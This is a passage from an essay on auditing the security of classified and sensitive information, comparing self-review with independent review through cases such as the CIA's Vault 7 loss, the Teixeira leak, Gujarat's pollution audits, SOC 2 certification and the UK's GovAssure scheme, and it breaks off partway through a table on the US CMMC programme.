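The task force was investigating the largest loss of data in the CIA's history. On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had the agency's tools for breaking into computers, a collection it called Vault 7. The task force concluded that an employee had copied them in spring 2016 from a software development network at the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the unit that built them. The CIA learned of the theft from the announcement, about a year later.

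Nobody had been monitoring what users did on that network, and its logs were poor, so the task force could say only that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The task force wrote that if a foreign government had stolen the tools and kept the theft secret, the CIA might still not have known.

The unit was largely in charge of its own security. For years, operational units had built computer systems outside the control of the agency's central IT staff because they wanted speed and particular functions. The task force found that the owners of these systems could decide "how or if they will police themselves". No single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure, so nobody was accountable for insecure ones.

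People in the unit shared administrator passwords. The unit had no effective controls on removable drives, and users could access old material indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were not kept in compartments limited to the people who worked on them. The task force blamed pressure to build new tools quickly and a culture that had put creativity and collaboration ahead of security for years.

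Experience usually helps an inside reviewer, but it makes workarounds like these harder to see. Someone who has shared a password for five years doesn't think of the sharing as a finding. The best witnesses are people who joined in the past few months, because they still remember what surprised them. A reviewer should also be suspicious when staff explain a breach of the rules as the way the work gets done, or when a waiver has no end date. Computer records can help, since an administrator account in use at two desks at once is probably shared.

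All of this happened on a network that had passed certification and accreditation, the formal approvals a government system needs before it goes into service. Staff at the Center for Cyber Intelligence pointed out that the network met every agency requirement at the time of the theft, and the task force agreed. The requirements for such systems did not include activity monitoring, although the CIA used it on its main office network, so a reviewer checking against them in 2016 could have correctly passed the network.

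An outside inspector who applied the same requirements would also have passed the network, so self-review was only partly at fault. The CIA had seen other agencies suffer large leaks and knew which safeguards it needed, but it was slow to extend them to the operational units' systems. The task force blamed spending choices and cultural resistance for the delay. But the unit's staff knew things that no checklist covered, and if someone had asked them whether a colleague could walk out with the tools and whether anyone would notice, they could probably have answered correctly in a minute.

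When a review checks only paperwork, the evidence file will contain policies, signatures and training certificates, but no record of anyone testing whether the controls worked. ISOO's inspectors found something similar in 2015 at agencies that had approved computer systems on certain conditions. In some cases, the inspectors saw no sign that anyone had a way to check whether those conditions were met.

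The Australian Signals Directorate has developed software that tests controls directly, according to ANAO's 2021 audit. One tool tests whether a department's rules on which programs may run can be bypassed, and reports any attempt that succeeds. Another compares a computer's settings and updates with the required standard, though it cannot check three of the eight recommended measures, including restrictions on administrator rights. A department that runs these tools on its own computers is still reviewing itself, but the result depends much less on what the person running them hopes to find.

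### Optimism about a vague standard

A reviewer who knows the rules and can see everything may still be too generous if the standard leaves room for it. Australia's four ratings for cyber security left a lot of room. From 2018, "ad hoc" meant that a body had partly met the requirements, "developing" that it had met most of them, "managing" that it had met them all, and "embedded" that it had exceeded them. The Australian Signals Directorate had a separate three-level scale for its recommended measures, and departments had to work out how the two scales fitted together.

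The two organisations responsible for the scales disagreed about how they matched. At a briefing in June 2020, the Attorney-General's Department indicated that levels one, two and three generally corresponded to ad hoc, developing and managing. The Signals Directorate told the auditors that ad hoc and developing described how much of level three a body had completed, not whether it was at level one or two. A department at level two could therefore call itself "developing" under the first interpretation, but might still be "ad hoc" under the second if it had completed little of level three. The disagreement was still unresolved in December 2020.

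The short description of the top rating asked for all eight of the Signals Directorate's recommended measures and regular testing. But the rating matched no level on the Directorate's own scale, and departments had no technical guidance on how to reach it. Departments also had to grade how fully they had considered 29 further security measures, from "partial" to "excelled". One official might answer "full" after a long meeting, and another only after months of analysis. The auditors considered the question subjective and could not see how the answer would relate to a department's actual security.

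Vague guidance does not excuse every wrong rating. The clearest part of the standard was that fully implementing one of the four compulsory measures meant reaching level three, yet the auditors found that the two bodies had wrongly claimed full implementation in 2021. Those bodies may have been reluctant to lower a good rating because of a few exceptions.

The Attorney-General's Department questioned some ratings, asking for more information 78 times in 2018–19 and 45 times the following year. But it was checking whether the written explanation justified the rating, and an official who believes a wrong rating is right can write a persuasive explanation for it.

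Having two people rate the same system without conferring can show whether the standard is at fault. If their ratings differ widely, the standard is probably vague. If they agree but the evidence supports a lower rating, they are probably both too optimistic. Many ratings exactly at the pass mark are also a warning sign, especially when the organisations have very different budgets and systems.

### How accurately people judge their own work

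Doctors are among the professionals whose self-ratings researchers have compared most closely with outside measures. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, screened 725 articles and found 17 that met their criteria. These studies compared doctors' self-ratings with results such as exam marks, performance with simulated patients and supervisors' ratings. Three of the studies made two comparisons each, for a total of 20.

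In 13 of the 20 comparisons, doctors' self-ratings had little or no relationship to the outside measure, or those who rated themselves higher did worse. In the other seven, higher self-ratings went with better results. In one study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms used in evidence-based medicine, then explained the terms to an interviewer who had not seen their ratings. Their explanations rarely matched the ratings and never exceeded them. In several studies, the least accurate self-ratings came from the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones.

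The reviewers called the quality of the evidence suboptimal. Ten of the 17 studies looked at trainees, alone or together with qualified doctors, and most did not hide the self-ratings from the outside assessors. The methods also varied too much to combine the results into one figure.

Research on other abilities points the same way. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined many earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their ability and their performance. Self-ratings therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation in performance (0.29 squared). *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review covering health, education and the workplace, reports that people tend to overrate themselves and that other people's predictions about them are sometimes more accurate than their own.

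These correlations show whether people who rate themselves higher do better, but not whether everyone's rating is too high. If every department rated itself exactly 20 points too high, the correlation would be perfect. The low correlations are therefore a reason to doubt that self-ratings can identify the weakest department, but evidence that departments exaggerate has to come from checks like the Australian and British ones.

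The doctors were also judging their own skill, while a security reviewer often judges objects, such as whether a safe has an approval label. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings were more accurate when people judged something specific, and when the task was objective, familiar or simple. Language learners seem to rate themselves more accurately than average. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found a correlation of 0.466 between their self-ratings and their performance, across 67 studies and more than 68,500 people. The correlation varied with the criteria they had for rating themselves and with training, both of which an agency can control.

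The research therefore applies quite well to a manager rating her department's "resilience" out of four, but hardly at all to a clerk counting documents. It is also of little help in understanding reviewers who see a fault clearly but don't report it.

### What Teixeira's colleagues saw

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman, worked on the computer systems of an intelligence wing at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He shared Top Secret material, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, with a group of users on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

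The Air Force's inspector general separately investigated the wing, covering both compliance with the rules and the unit's environment, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*. The inquiry found that people in the unit had learned that Teixeira was seeking out intelligence and had failed to act properly. It found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing it on (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

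His supervisors had seen warning signs, however. According to memoranda that prosecutors filed in court, supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. In January 2023 someone saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. The inspector general concluded that at least three people in his chain of supervision knew of as many as four questionable episodes. A few members of the unit knew more and deliberately held back the full details because they feared that security officials might "overreact". The inspector general thought the leak would probably have ended several months earlier if any of them had come forward.

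A supervisor who handles a concern about a colleague privately is also deciding that the colleague is harmless, usually without knowing what other supervisors have seen. Loyalty can make this feel like good judgement. If a supervisor thinks that a young airman is merely too curious, a quiet warning seems proportionate, because the airman could lose his clearance and his job if he were formally reported.

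An ordinary self-inspection would probably not have uncovered this. Every document could have been correctly marked, and an inspector who interviewed the staff would have been talking to the people who were keeping quiet. It is better to compare what people remember with what the files contain. A busy unit with no recorded incidents in several years is more likely to have settled them privately than to have had none. The reviewer can ask people when they last had to correct a colleague, then look for the report.

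The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty, and removed the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). These penalties gave supervisors elsewhere a strong reason to report a colleague early, but they may have discouraged supervisors who had already let one episode pass and now wanted to hide their own lapse.

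Reviewers have a similar problem when they must submit their report to the person they are judging. A security officer in a US agency who thinks the classification programme is badly run must tell the official who runs it, and may depend on that official for promotion. MORSECORP's head of security eventually took his company to court, but few reviewers can be expected to do that.

Fear often shows in the difference between a reviewer's notes and her final report. A fault that was "serious" in the notes may become an "opportunity for improvement" in the report, or the report may blame junior staff for every fault and never mention a manager's decision. A reviewer who doesn't know the rules won't have noted the fault at all. If the notes were kept, comparing them with the report helps to distinguish fear from ignorance.

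### What self-review does well

The Teixeira case is also a good argument for relying on insiders, because the people who worked beside him noticed that he was reading things he shouldn't have been. An inspector who visited for a few days every few years would have seen an airman at a computer, which was normal for his job. The unit failed at the next step, which was reporting what his colleagues had noticed.

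Insiders also know when the work has changed. A research unit at one agency ISOO visited in 2015 regularly reviewed whether its projects were still worth pursuing and checked its classification guides at the same time, sometimes every six months. ISOO called this the strongest commitment to up-to-date guidance it had seen in the executive branch. An outsider would first have had to find out that a project had changed.

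People who work with secrets can often spot wrong classifications, which are among the hardest faults for a reviewer to find. Agencies reported 952 formal challenges to classifications in fiscal year 2015. Of the 814 that agencies had decided, just over half led to a change in the classification of at least part of the material. Some challengers worked for a different agency from the one that classified the information. The figure is good evidence that users of documents can spot errors, but it is not an error rate, because people presumably make a formal challenge only when they have a strong case.

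Self-review is also cheap enough to do on a large scale. In 2015, agencies' own staff checked about 80 times as many documents for a single marking rule as ISOO's inspectors read in total. Outside auditors may also not want to take over the job. When an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the national auditor review agencies' cyber security every year for five years, the auditor-general, Grant Hehir, questioned the idea. According to iTnews' *Audits alone won't solve govt cyber woes*, he first wanted agencies to have internal checks and incentives to improve. A yearly audit will mostly find the same faults again if nobody inside is fixing them.

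Keeping a review inside the organisation also limits how many people see the secrets. This matters most when the reviewer has to read the material, for example to decide whether it is correctly classified. It matters less for many other checks, because an outsider can count numbered disks, test an alarm or compare an access log with a staff list without opening any files. Keeping outsiders away also does not stop insiders from stealing secrets, as happened with the CIA's hacking tools.

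Staff may tell a colleague what they would not tell an inspector, provided that nobody will use it against them. In 2018–19, most of the Australian bodies under the national security rules admitted that they did not fully meet the cyber security policy. Those with the lowest ratings said their reasons included too little money, outside IT contractors they could not control, and requirements they did not fully understand. An auditor can establish that updates are missing, but usually has to ask the staff why. The Attorney-General's Department was not a regulator and did not punish low ratings. In 2020 it and the Signals Directorate discussed offering extra help to the bodies with the lowest ratings, but ANAO noted that such help could miss those that had overrated themselves.

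Insiders can be very harsh when they are writing for their own leaders. The CIA's task force called day-to-day security in the unit that lost the hacking tools "woefully lax", and blamed the wider agency as well. Its report was for internal use only, but part of it became public after it was used as evidence in a court case and Senator Ron Wyden obtained the redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The task force might have been more guarded if it had expected publication. But it was also writing after WikiLeaks had made the loss impossible to deny, so its frankness does not prove that the unit would have been as frank about itself a year earlier.

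Self-review works best on faults that are common, visible and easy to check against a clear rule, which are roughly the conditions under which Zell and Krizan found that people judge themselves well. A unit that looks every day will find an open safe, an unmarked paragraph or a missing disk long before an inspector arrives. It will also probably be the first to notice that a colleague is behaving oddly or that a secret is out of date. Australian auditors have found former staff still using their old login accounts, which ought to be just as easy to catch, perhaps because the people who know that a colleague has left are not the ones who close the account. Self-review is much less likely to catch a habit that the whole unit shares or a bad decision by the manager who will read the report, and doing it more often will not help much with either.

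## Where independent reviewers fail and how they are kept honest

An outside reviewer can notice a habit that a whole unit shares, and she has no reason to go easy on the manager who will read her report unless that manager is paying her. The best evidence on how much payment matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 factories, then measured whether the auditors reported truthfully.

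### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. They sent the results to the state pollution regulator, which could fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity.

The scheme had many safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But the factories chose the auditors and paid them directly, and hardly anyone checked the results. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (then about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant,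 the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers before the study that the audits were unreliable.

The new system began in 2009 at 233 of the factories, while the other 240 kept the old one. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 233 an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

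Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 84.5% of readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that only 55.7% were, so about 29% of the readings were false passes. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors who invented readings presumably chose numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd.

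The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors apparently still adjusted their figures, because 39% of the auditors' dust readings fell in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading at a factory assigned to them than at one that had hired them. These firms knew how to measure pollution, but whether they reported it honestly depended on who was paying them.

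The factories responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. That can be a large reduction, since a standard deviation for one common measure of water pollution was nearly seven times the legal limit. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and seems to have come mostly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, so the worst polluters improved but generally stayed above the limits.

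Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell how much each one contributed. The auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers doubted that the parts would work well alone. An auditor on a fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody rechecks her work, and rechecks do little if factories can keep hiring the most lenient firm.

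### What carries over to security

The lesson about payment probably applies to security reviews, because the incentive is the same. Duflo and colleagues cite an example from finance, Strobl and Xia's 2011 comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

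Rechecking is harder to copy in security reviews. Some security controls can be rechecked, just as a chimney can be measured again with the same instrument. A second reviewer can test the same alarm or look for the same missing source list. But two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a paragraph needs to be secret, and an accuracy bonus would then reward the first for guessing the second's opinion. Each recheck also gives more people access to the material.

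Random assignment needs a reasonable pool of reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. A highly restricted weapons programme might have only three outsiders with the right clearance, all of whom know each other. Even then, the programme can let someone else choose among them.

Gujarat's factories also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. ISOO has no comparable penalty for government agencies, so more honest reviews might change their behaviour less.

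Honest reviews also cost more. The flat fee was almost double what factories had been paying, and the researchers covered it with money they had raised for the experiment. A government copying the system would need to fund it through a levy on the organisations under review or from its own budget. People would probably complain, correctly, that the old reviews were cheaper.

### Certificates that the client buys

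Companies that want to reassure customers about their security often buy a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certification. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an accounting firm's assessment of a company's controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certification body checks whether the company meets it. In both cases the company under review usually chooses and pays the reviewer, as Gujarat's factories did.

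In some ways the incentives are worse. The company wants the certificate to win contracts, and its customers may want it mainly so that their purchasing departments can approve the deal. Nobody involved wants a list of faults. The consultant who gave MORSECORP a low score was also working for the company under review, but a company that hires a consultant to find out what is wrong has little reason to want a flattering report.

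In 2026 Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these certificates, faced accusations that it had also supplied the conclusions. It promised certification in days rather than weeks or months, using AI agents to collect evidence and write reports, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. One of its founders told the magazine in January that it had more than 1,000 customers. A group of anonymous former customers then published an investigation based on a leaked spreadsheet, alleging that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, Corporate Compliance Insights reported. They also accused an auditor of putting ready-made test procedures and conclusions into drafts.

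Delve's founders denied the allegations. In an April video, they called them a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Of the two main allegations, the near-identical text across reports is fairly weak evidence of fraud, because reports on standard controls naturally share a lot of wording. The other, that conclusions were written before anyone had done the tests, would be much more serious if true.

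The case cannot show how common such practices are. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says they are probably unusual but acknowledges that nobody can tell. The Gujarat case suggests comparing the price with the work to find them. If a firm charges less than it would cost to test the controls on its list, it has probably not tested all of them. A reader can also compare several reports by the same firm. *The Delve Scandal* argues that a record of no incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make a customer curious, as thousands of readings just under the limit should have made Gujarat's regulator curious.

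An honestly issued certificate can also mislead, because people assume it covers more than the reviewer tested. A company could have a sound report on its billing system while its most sensitive files are on a server that no assessor has examined. The lawyers advise customers to ask which systems the report covers, when they were tested and what has changed since.

The threat of losing their certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, because nobody repeated their measurements. In 2002 the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, with power to investigate and fine them. A similar body for security certificates could re-test a random share of certified organizations each year and publish which assessors had passed controls that didn't work. Clients would still pay their assessors, but assessors who passed faulty controls would risk being named publicly.

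### Five visits a year

Government inspectors don't have to please a client, but their usual problem is that there are too few of them. ISOO visited nine agencies in 2015 and five in 2024. In 1988 it oversaw about 70 agencies and offices. At five visits a year, it would need 14 years to visit that many once.

A small inspectorate can cover more ground, and still produce useful criticism, by asking agencies to send it paperwork. In fiscal year 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office read nine classification guides line by line and found deficiencies in eight. Two did not give a classification level for each piece of information, and three gave no specific reasons for classifying it or left too much to the reader's judgement.

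At one agency, ISOO's inspectors found a guide that met the rules, but when they interviewed employees, they learned that none of them used it and some did not know it existed. The same agency had four officials with authority to make original classification decisions, none of whom had made one in nearly 15 years. The inspectors would have missed the unused guide if they had stayed in their own office. ISOO now plans shorter, more frequent visits, which seems a sensible compromise, though a shorter visit leaves less time for interviews.

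The inspectors general of US departments have also lost capacity. The average office in a Cabinet department had 19% fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024, according to *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group that campaigns for better government. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, these offices issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than they had between 2020 and 2024.

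Part of that fall may be temporary, because the government shut down for 43 days that autumn, nearly a quarter of the six-month period. The figures also count every kind of audit, so it is unclear from them how many security reviews were lost. But the three offices with the deepest staff cuts, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, of between 54% and 59%. Three offices are a small sample, but an office that loses a quarter of its staff probably cannot investigate as much as before.

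An inspector general's office that loses staff will probably drop optional work first. The Justice Department's inspector general had to audit classification in 2013 because Congress required it, but most investigations are at an inspector general's discretion. Auditors discovered the FBI's uncounted hard drives because they noticed them while examining something else and followed up. An office with no spare time is less likely to do that.

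### Notice, knowledge and access

Even in Gujarat's reformed audits, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters or run its boiler more gently on the day. An office that expects inspectors can likewise lock its safes, close the propped-open door and remind everyone to wear a badge. It is much harder to invent a year of access logs or teach staff to use a guide they have never opened. An inspector who has to give notice should therefore spend most of her time on records and interviews, and treat a tidy office as weak evidence.

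Surprise visits are difficult in a secure building because its guards are there to stop people who arrive without an appointment. The inspectorate could send its staff's clearance details at the start of the year without giving visit dates. It could also copy Gujarat's colleges and make short return visits to a random fifth of sites a week or two after the announced visit. Security managers would know that a return visit was possible but could not plan for it.

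Outsiders may also lack technical knowledge. Gujarat's auditors had it, which is why the change in how they were paid worked so well. Independence does not help a reviewer who cannot tell a good control from a bad one, and she may rely on explanations from the people whose work she is reviewing. She can also find faults that aren't there, as happened at the Kansas City Plant. A right of appeal like the plant's takes few resources to provide, but a body separate from both sides should decide the appeals.

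Expertise can also be split between professions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that people who test AI models understand how models behave, while cyber security specialists have decades of experience controlling access. It calls for the two groups to work together much more. A mixed team costs more, and each member has to trust the others' judgement on part of the work.

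The reviewed organisation's control over access may matter more than either problem. If an agency head objects to an inspection, ISOO has to wait for the president's decision, and the Energy Department's inspectors agreed not to examine two subjects at Los Alamos. The final report should always list such exclusions, so that readers don't assume "no faults found" covers them.

### Inspectors who can be dismissed

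Under Gujarat's old system, factories could replace auditors who reported too much pollution. The new system worked partly because factories lost that power. Government inspectors need similar protection from anyone their reports might embarrass.

US inspectors general have some protection from the departments they examine because the president appoints them, but they have had little protection from the president. According to the Partnership for Public Service, President Trump fired 11 of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments. Their successors may do honest work, but one who wants to keep the job might avoid a subject without being asked to, and there would be no record of the decision.

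A department can also control its reviewers less visibly, by delaying their reports. Inspectors general must report to Congress every six months, but they give the report to the head of their department first. The department head may not edit it, and has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to make it public. The Homeland Security Department's report for the six months to September 2025 took nine months to reach the public. The inspector general's office blamed government shutdowns, which did disrupt its work. But when a report is late, outsiders often cannot tell whether the inspectors were slow to finish it or the department was slow to release it.

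A legislature could appoint inspectors for a fixed term and allow their removal only for stated reasons, such as misconduct. It could also have them send each report directly to a committee on the day they finish it. But a protected inspector can be lazy or wrong for years, so her work needs rechecking even more than a hired inspector's does.

Some people suggest changing reviewers regularly instead. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation for company auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its audits were still unreliable. The experiment did not test rotation, so the audits might have been even worse without it. But a new reviewer chosen by the factory has much the same reason to please it as the old one.

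### One more person with access

People who hold secrets have a serious objection to any outside review. Each reviewer is another person who might steal or leak the material, and each reviewer's computer is another one an attacker could break into.

How much risk an inspector adds depends on how many people already have access. If everyone with access is equally likely to leak, three inspectors raise the risk by less than 1% in a building open to 395 people, like the one where the FBI kept its old drives, and by half in a programme with six members. So the objection is weak for most holdings but strong for the most sensitive ones.

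The equal-risk assumption understates the risk from reviewers in one respect. An inspector visits many organisations, and her notes describe faults that they have not yet fixed. A thief might prefer those notes to any single secret. Hurel and colleagues rated the types of access that outside testers of AI models may need, and considered accidental exposure a high risk for both test results and models.

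Few reviewers are publicly known to have leaked. The people who took the WikiLeaks documents, the CIA's hacking tools and the intelligence that reached Discord all worked for the organisations they took them from. This is weak evidence that reviewers are more trustworthy than staff, because there are far fewer reviewers.

Giving outsiders access has gone wrong in other settings, and a careless reviewer could fail in the same ways. In February 2023 Meta sent its AI model LLaMA to approved researchers without adequate limits on what they could do with the files, and the whole model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta's mistake was to send the files out at all. In August 2025 thieves stole the login tokens that gave a chatbot access to many companies' Salesforce customer databases, and used them to copy large amounts of data.

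### What the safeguards cost

Hurel and colleagues propose safeguards for outside access to AI models, many of which would suit any review of sensitive material. Google supported their project, which drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Such ties would raise questions about any reviewer, so they are a reason to look closely at how the proposals treat the companies' interests. The table includes most of their main ideas, along with the much older practice of reading material where it is kept.

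| Safeguard | How it reduces the risk | What it costs in rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Security screening of reviewers | Excludes people with known reasons to steal | A smaller choice of reviewers, more of them former insiders |
| Reading only on the holder's premises | No copies leave the building | Less time, and dependence on staff to fetch things |
| Computers that block exports | A reviewer's stolen laptop contains no secrets | She may be unable to use her own testing tools |
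| Access only to what the task needs | A stolen login opens very little | She cannot easily follow an unexpected lead |
| Logs of everything she does | Misuse leaves a trace | The holder can see what has caught her interest |
| Logins that expire automatically | No forgotten accounts remain | Almost nothing |

The first safeguard is to give reviewers logins that expire. A reviewer's account is even easier to forget than a former employee's, since no personnel office records the day the reviewer leaves.

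Screening and logging are more awkward because they can give the reviewed organisation power over its reviewer. If a company decides who is trustworthy enough to examine it, it can reject a strict reviewer on security grounds without ever giving the real reason. Hurel and colleagues also want each tester's own security assessed before access begins. This is a sound precaution, but someone other than the company under review should do it. A third party could also keep the logs and open them only if it suspected a leak. This would cost money, and the third party would itself become a target.

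Grading access is the most promising way to reduce what an outsider sees. For AI models, the paper uses three levels. At the lowest, testers can only send the model questions and read its answers. They can try only a limited number of questions, and may misunderstand why the model answered as it did. At the middle level, testers get some information about the model's inner workings and may be able to train it further. At the highest, they can examine the weights, the training data and the developer's documents. Hurel and colleagues accept that cutting access can leave risks undiscovered, and they found no agreed minimum level of access.

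The trade-off is easier for most security reviews than for tests of a model's behaviour, which require using the model, because most security checks do not involve reading the secrets. A very small number of cleared reviewers could do the necessary reading on site, while colleagues with less access did everything else.

Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require testers to destroy the data they have received. This would limit leaks but make reviews harder to check, because nobody could later establish whether a reviewer's conclusions followed from her evidence. Gujarat's colleges could return to the chimney and measure again, but a security reviewer's successor may find that the logs have been overwritten and the access list has changed. The holder could instead keep a copy of the evidence on its own premises, under a seal that it cannot replace unnoticed, for a second reviewer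 to open there.

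## Combining the two kinds of review and getting faults corrected

Outside reviewers can check the sealed evidence file from someone else's review in far less time than a full inspection takes, so a few of them can check many more reviews. Britain's GovAssure scheme works on this principle. The US Defense Department planned to choose the reviewer for its contractors according to the sensitivity of the information, and ISOO has begun using data to decide where to send its inspectors. All three arrangements can still fail if nobody corrects the faults.

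### One system in GovAssure

The Government Security Group's *GovAssure guidance* (2025) sets out the five stages of GovAssure, a verified self-assessment. The process ends with a report by the reviewer. The UK Government's *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026) is a sample report on a "Test system" at a fictional "Ministry of Ministries". The reviewer's comments are filler text, so they do not show how blunt real reviewers are, but the layout and sample ratings show how a reviewer records a disagreement.

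In the first stage, the ministry's staff write down its mission and essential services. In the second, they list the critical systems behind those services, decide how many to assess that year, and give each one a baseline or enhanced profile, which sets the results it should reach. The Test system gets the baseline profile. The scheme excludes systems that handle Secret or Top Secret material.

In the third stage, the ministry uses an online form to rate the system against the Cyber Assessment Framework, a standard from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The specimen has 39 outcomes, such as secure backups, grouped under 14 principles. Staff rate each outcome as achieved, partially achieved or not achieved, and the system meets a principle only if every outcome under it reaches the target.

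The reviewer starts work in the fourth stage. She receives the evidence and a document describing the scope, and puts her own rating next to the ministry's. The table gives four of the specimen's sample results.

| Outcome | Ministry's rating | Reviewer's rating | Meets the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities | Achieved | Not achieved | No |
| Risk management process | Not achieved | Partially achieved | Yes |
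| Secure by design | Achieved | Not achieved | No |
| Stored data | Achieved | Partially achieved | Yes |

The baseline accepts partial achievement of some outcomes, so a reviewer can lower a rating without failing the system. The ministry claimed to meet the target on 36 of the 39 outcomes, and the reviewer put the number at 34. She had moved three outcomes from meeting the target to missing it and one the other way, so the totals differed by only two although the two sides disagreed about four outcomes.

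In the fifth stage, the reviewer delivers her recommendations. The specimen contains 20, each attached to a numbered risk. Seven have priority because they concern outcomes that missed the target, and the other 13 concern outcomes that met it. None has a deadline or a named person responsible. The ministry then completes an improvement plan with help from a government cyber adviser, and any deadlines and names would have to go in that plan.

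Organisations that don't have to use an independent assessor may use peer review instead. This is presumably cheaper, but reviewers may be lenient if they expect the colleagues they are reviewing to review them the following year. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that the verified results go to the Government Cyber Unit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2025). At least one body outside the department under review therefore sees results from many departments and can spot weaknesses they share.

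### Re-checking a unit's own work

A reviewer can also estimate how many faults a unit misses. In an invented example, a unit checks all 1,000 of its access permissions, each of which lets one person open one set of files, and reports that 20 (2%) are wrong. An outsider then checks a random sample of 100 without seeing the unit's answers. She finds 12 faults, two of which the unit had caught.

Her sample puts the true fault rate at about 12%, or 120 faulty permissions. She can also estimate how many the unit missed. Of the 98 permissions in her sample that the unit had passed, 10 were faulty. If the same share of all 980 that the unit passed are faulty, it missed about 100 and caught 20, so its miss rate is

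100 / (100 + 20) = 83%

The 95% range for the number of missed faults is about 50 to 175, so the true fault rate is probably between 7% and 20%, and the unit's miss rate between about 70% and 90%.

If the unit had been right that only 20 permissions were faulty, the outsider would have expected to find two. The chance of finding 12 or more is the sum, for every k from 12 to 20, of

C(20, k) × C(980, 100 − k) / C(1000, 100)

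which comes to about one in 30 million. Strictly, a single fault that the unit had passed is enough to prove its list incomplete. The calculation is still useful because it disposes of the unit's most likely defence, that its rate was about right and the outsider drew an unlucky batch.

This assumes that the outsider made no mistakes. Before anyone publishes the 83%, she should go through the 10 disputed permissions with the unit, which may have a good reason for some of them. She should also look for what the 10 have in common. If they all belong to people who have changed jobs, the unit probably never compares its permissions with personnel records, and doing so regularly could fix most of the problem.

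If she had found only the two faults that the unit already knew about, the unit could still have missed nearly 30 among the permissions she didn't check, which is more than it caught. A re-check of 100 permissions is therefore large enough to expose a bad self-inspection but too small to prove that one was good.

### Matching the reviewer to the sensitivity

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sorts contractors into three levels by the information they handle. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, sets out the requirements, and Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) describes who was to check that contractors met them. Level 2 has 110 requirements, the same ones MORSECORP wrongly claimed to have nearly met.

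| Level | Information | Requirements | Planned reviewer | Reviewer during the 2026 pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, such as non-public material produced under a contract | 15 | The contractor | The contractor |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | A hired assessor for most, the contractor for a few | The contractor |
| 3 | Certain controlled unclassified information | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors | The contractor, at level 2 |

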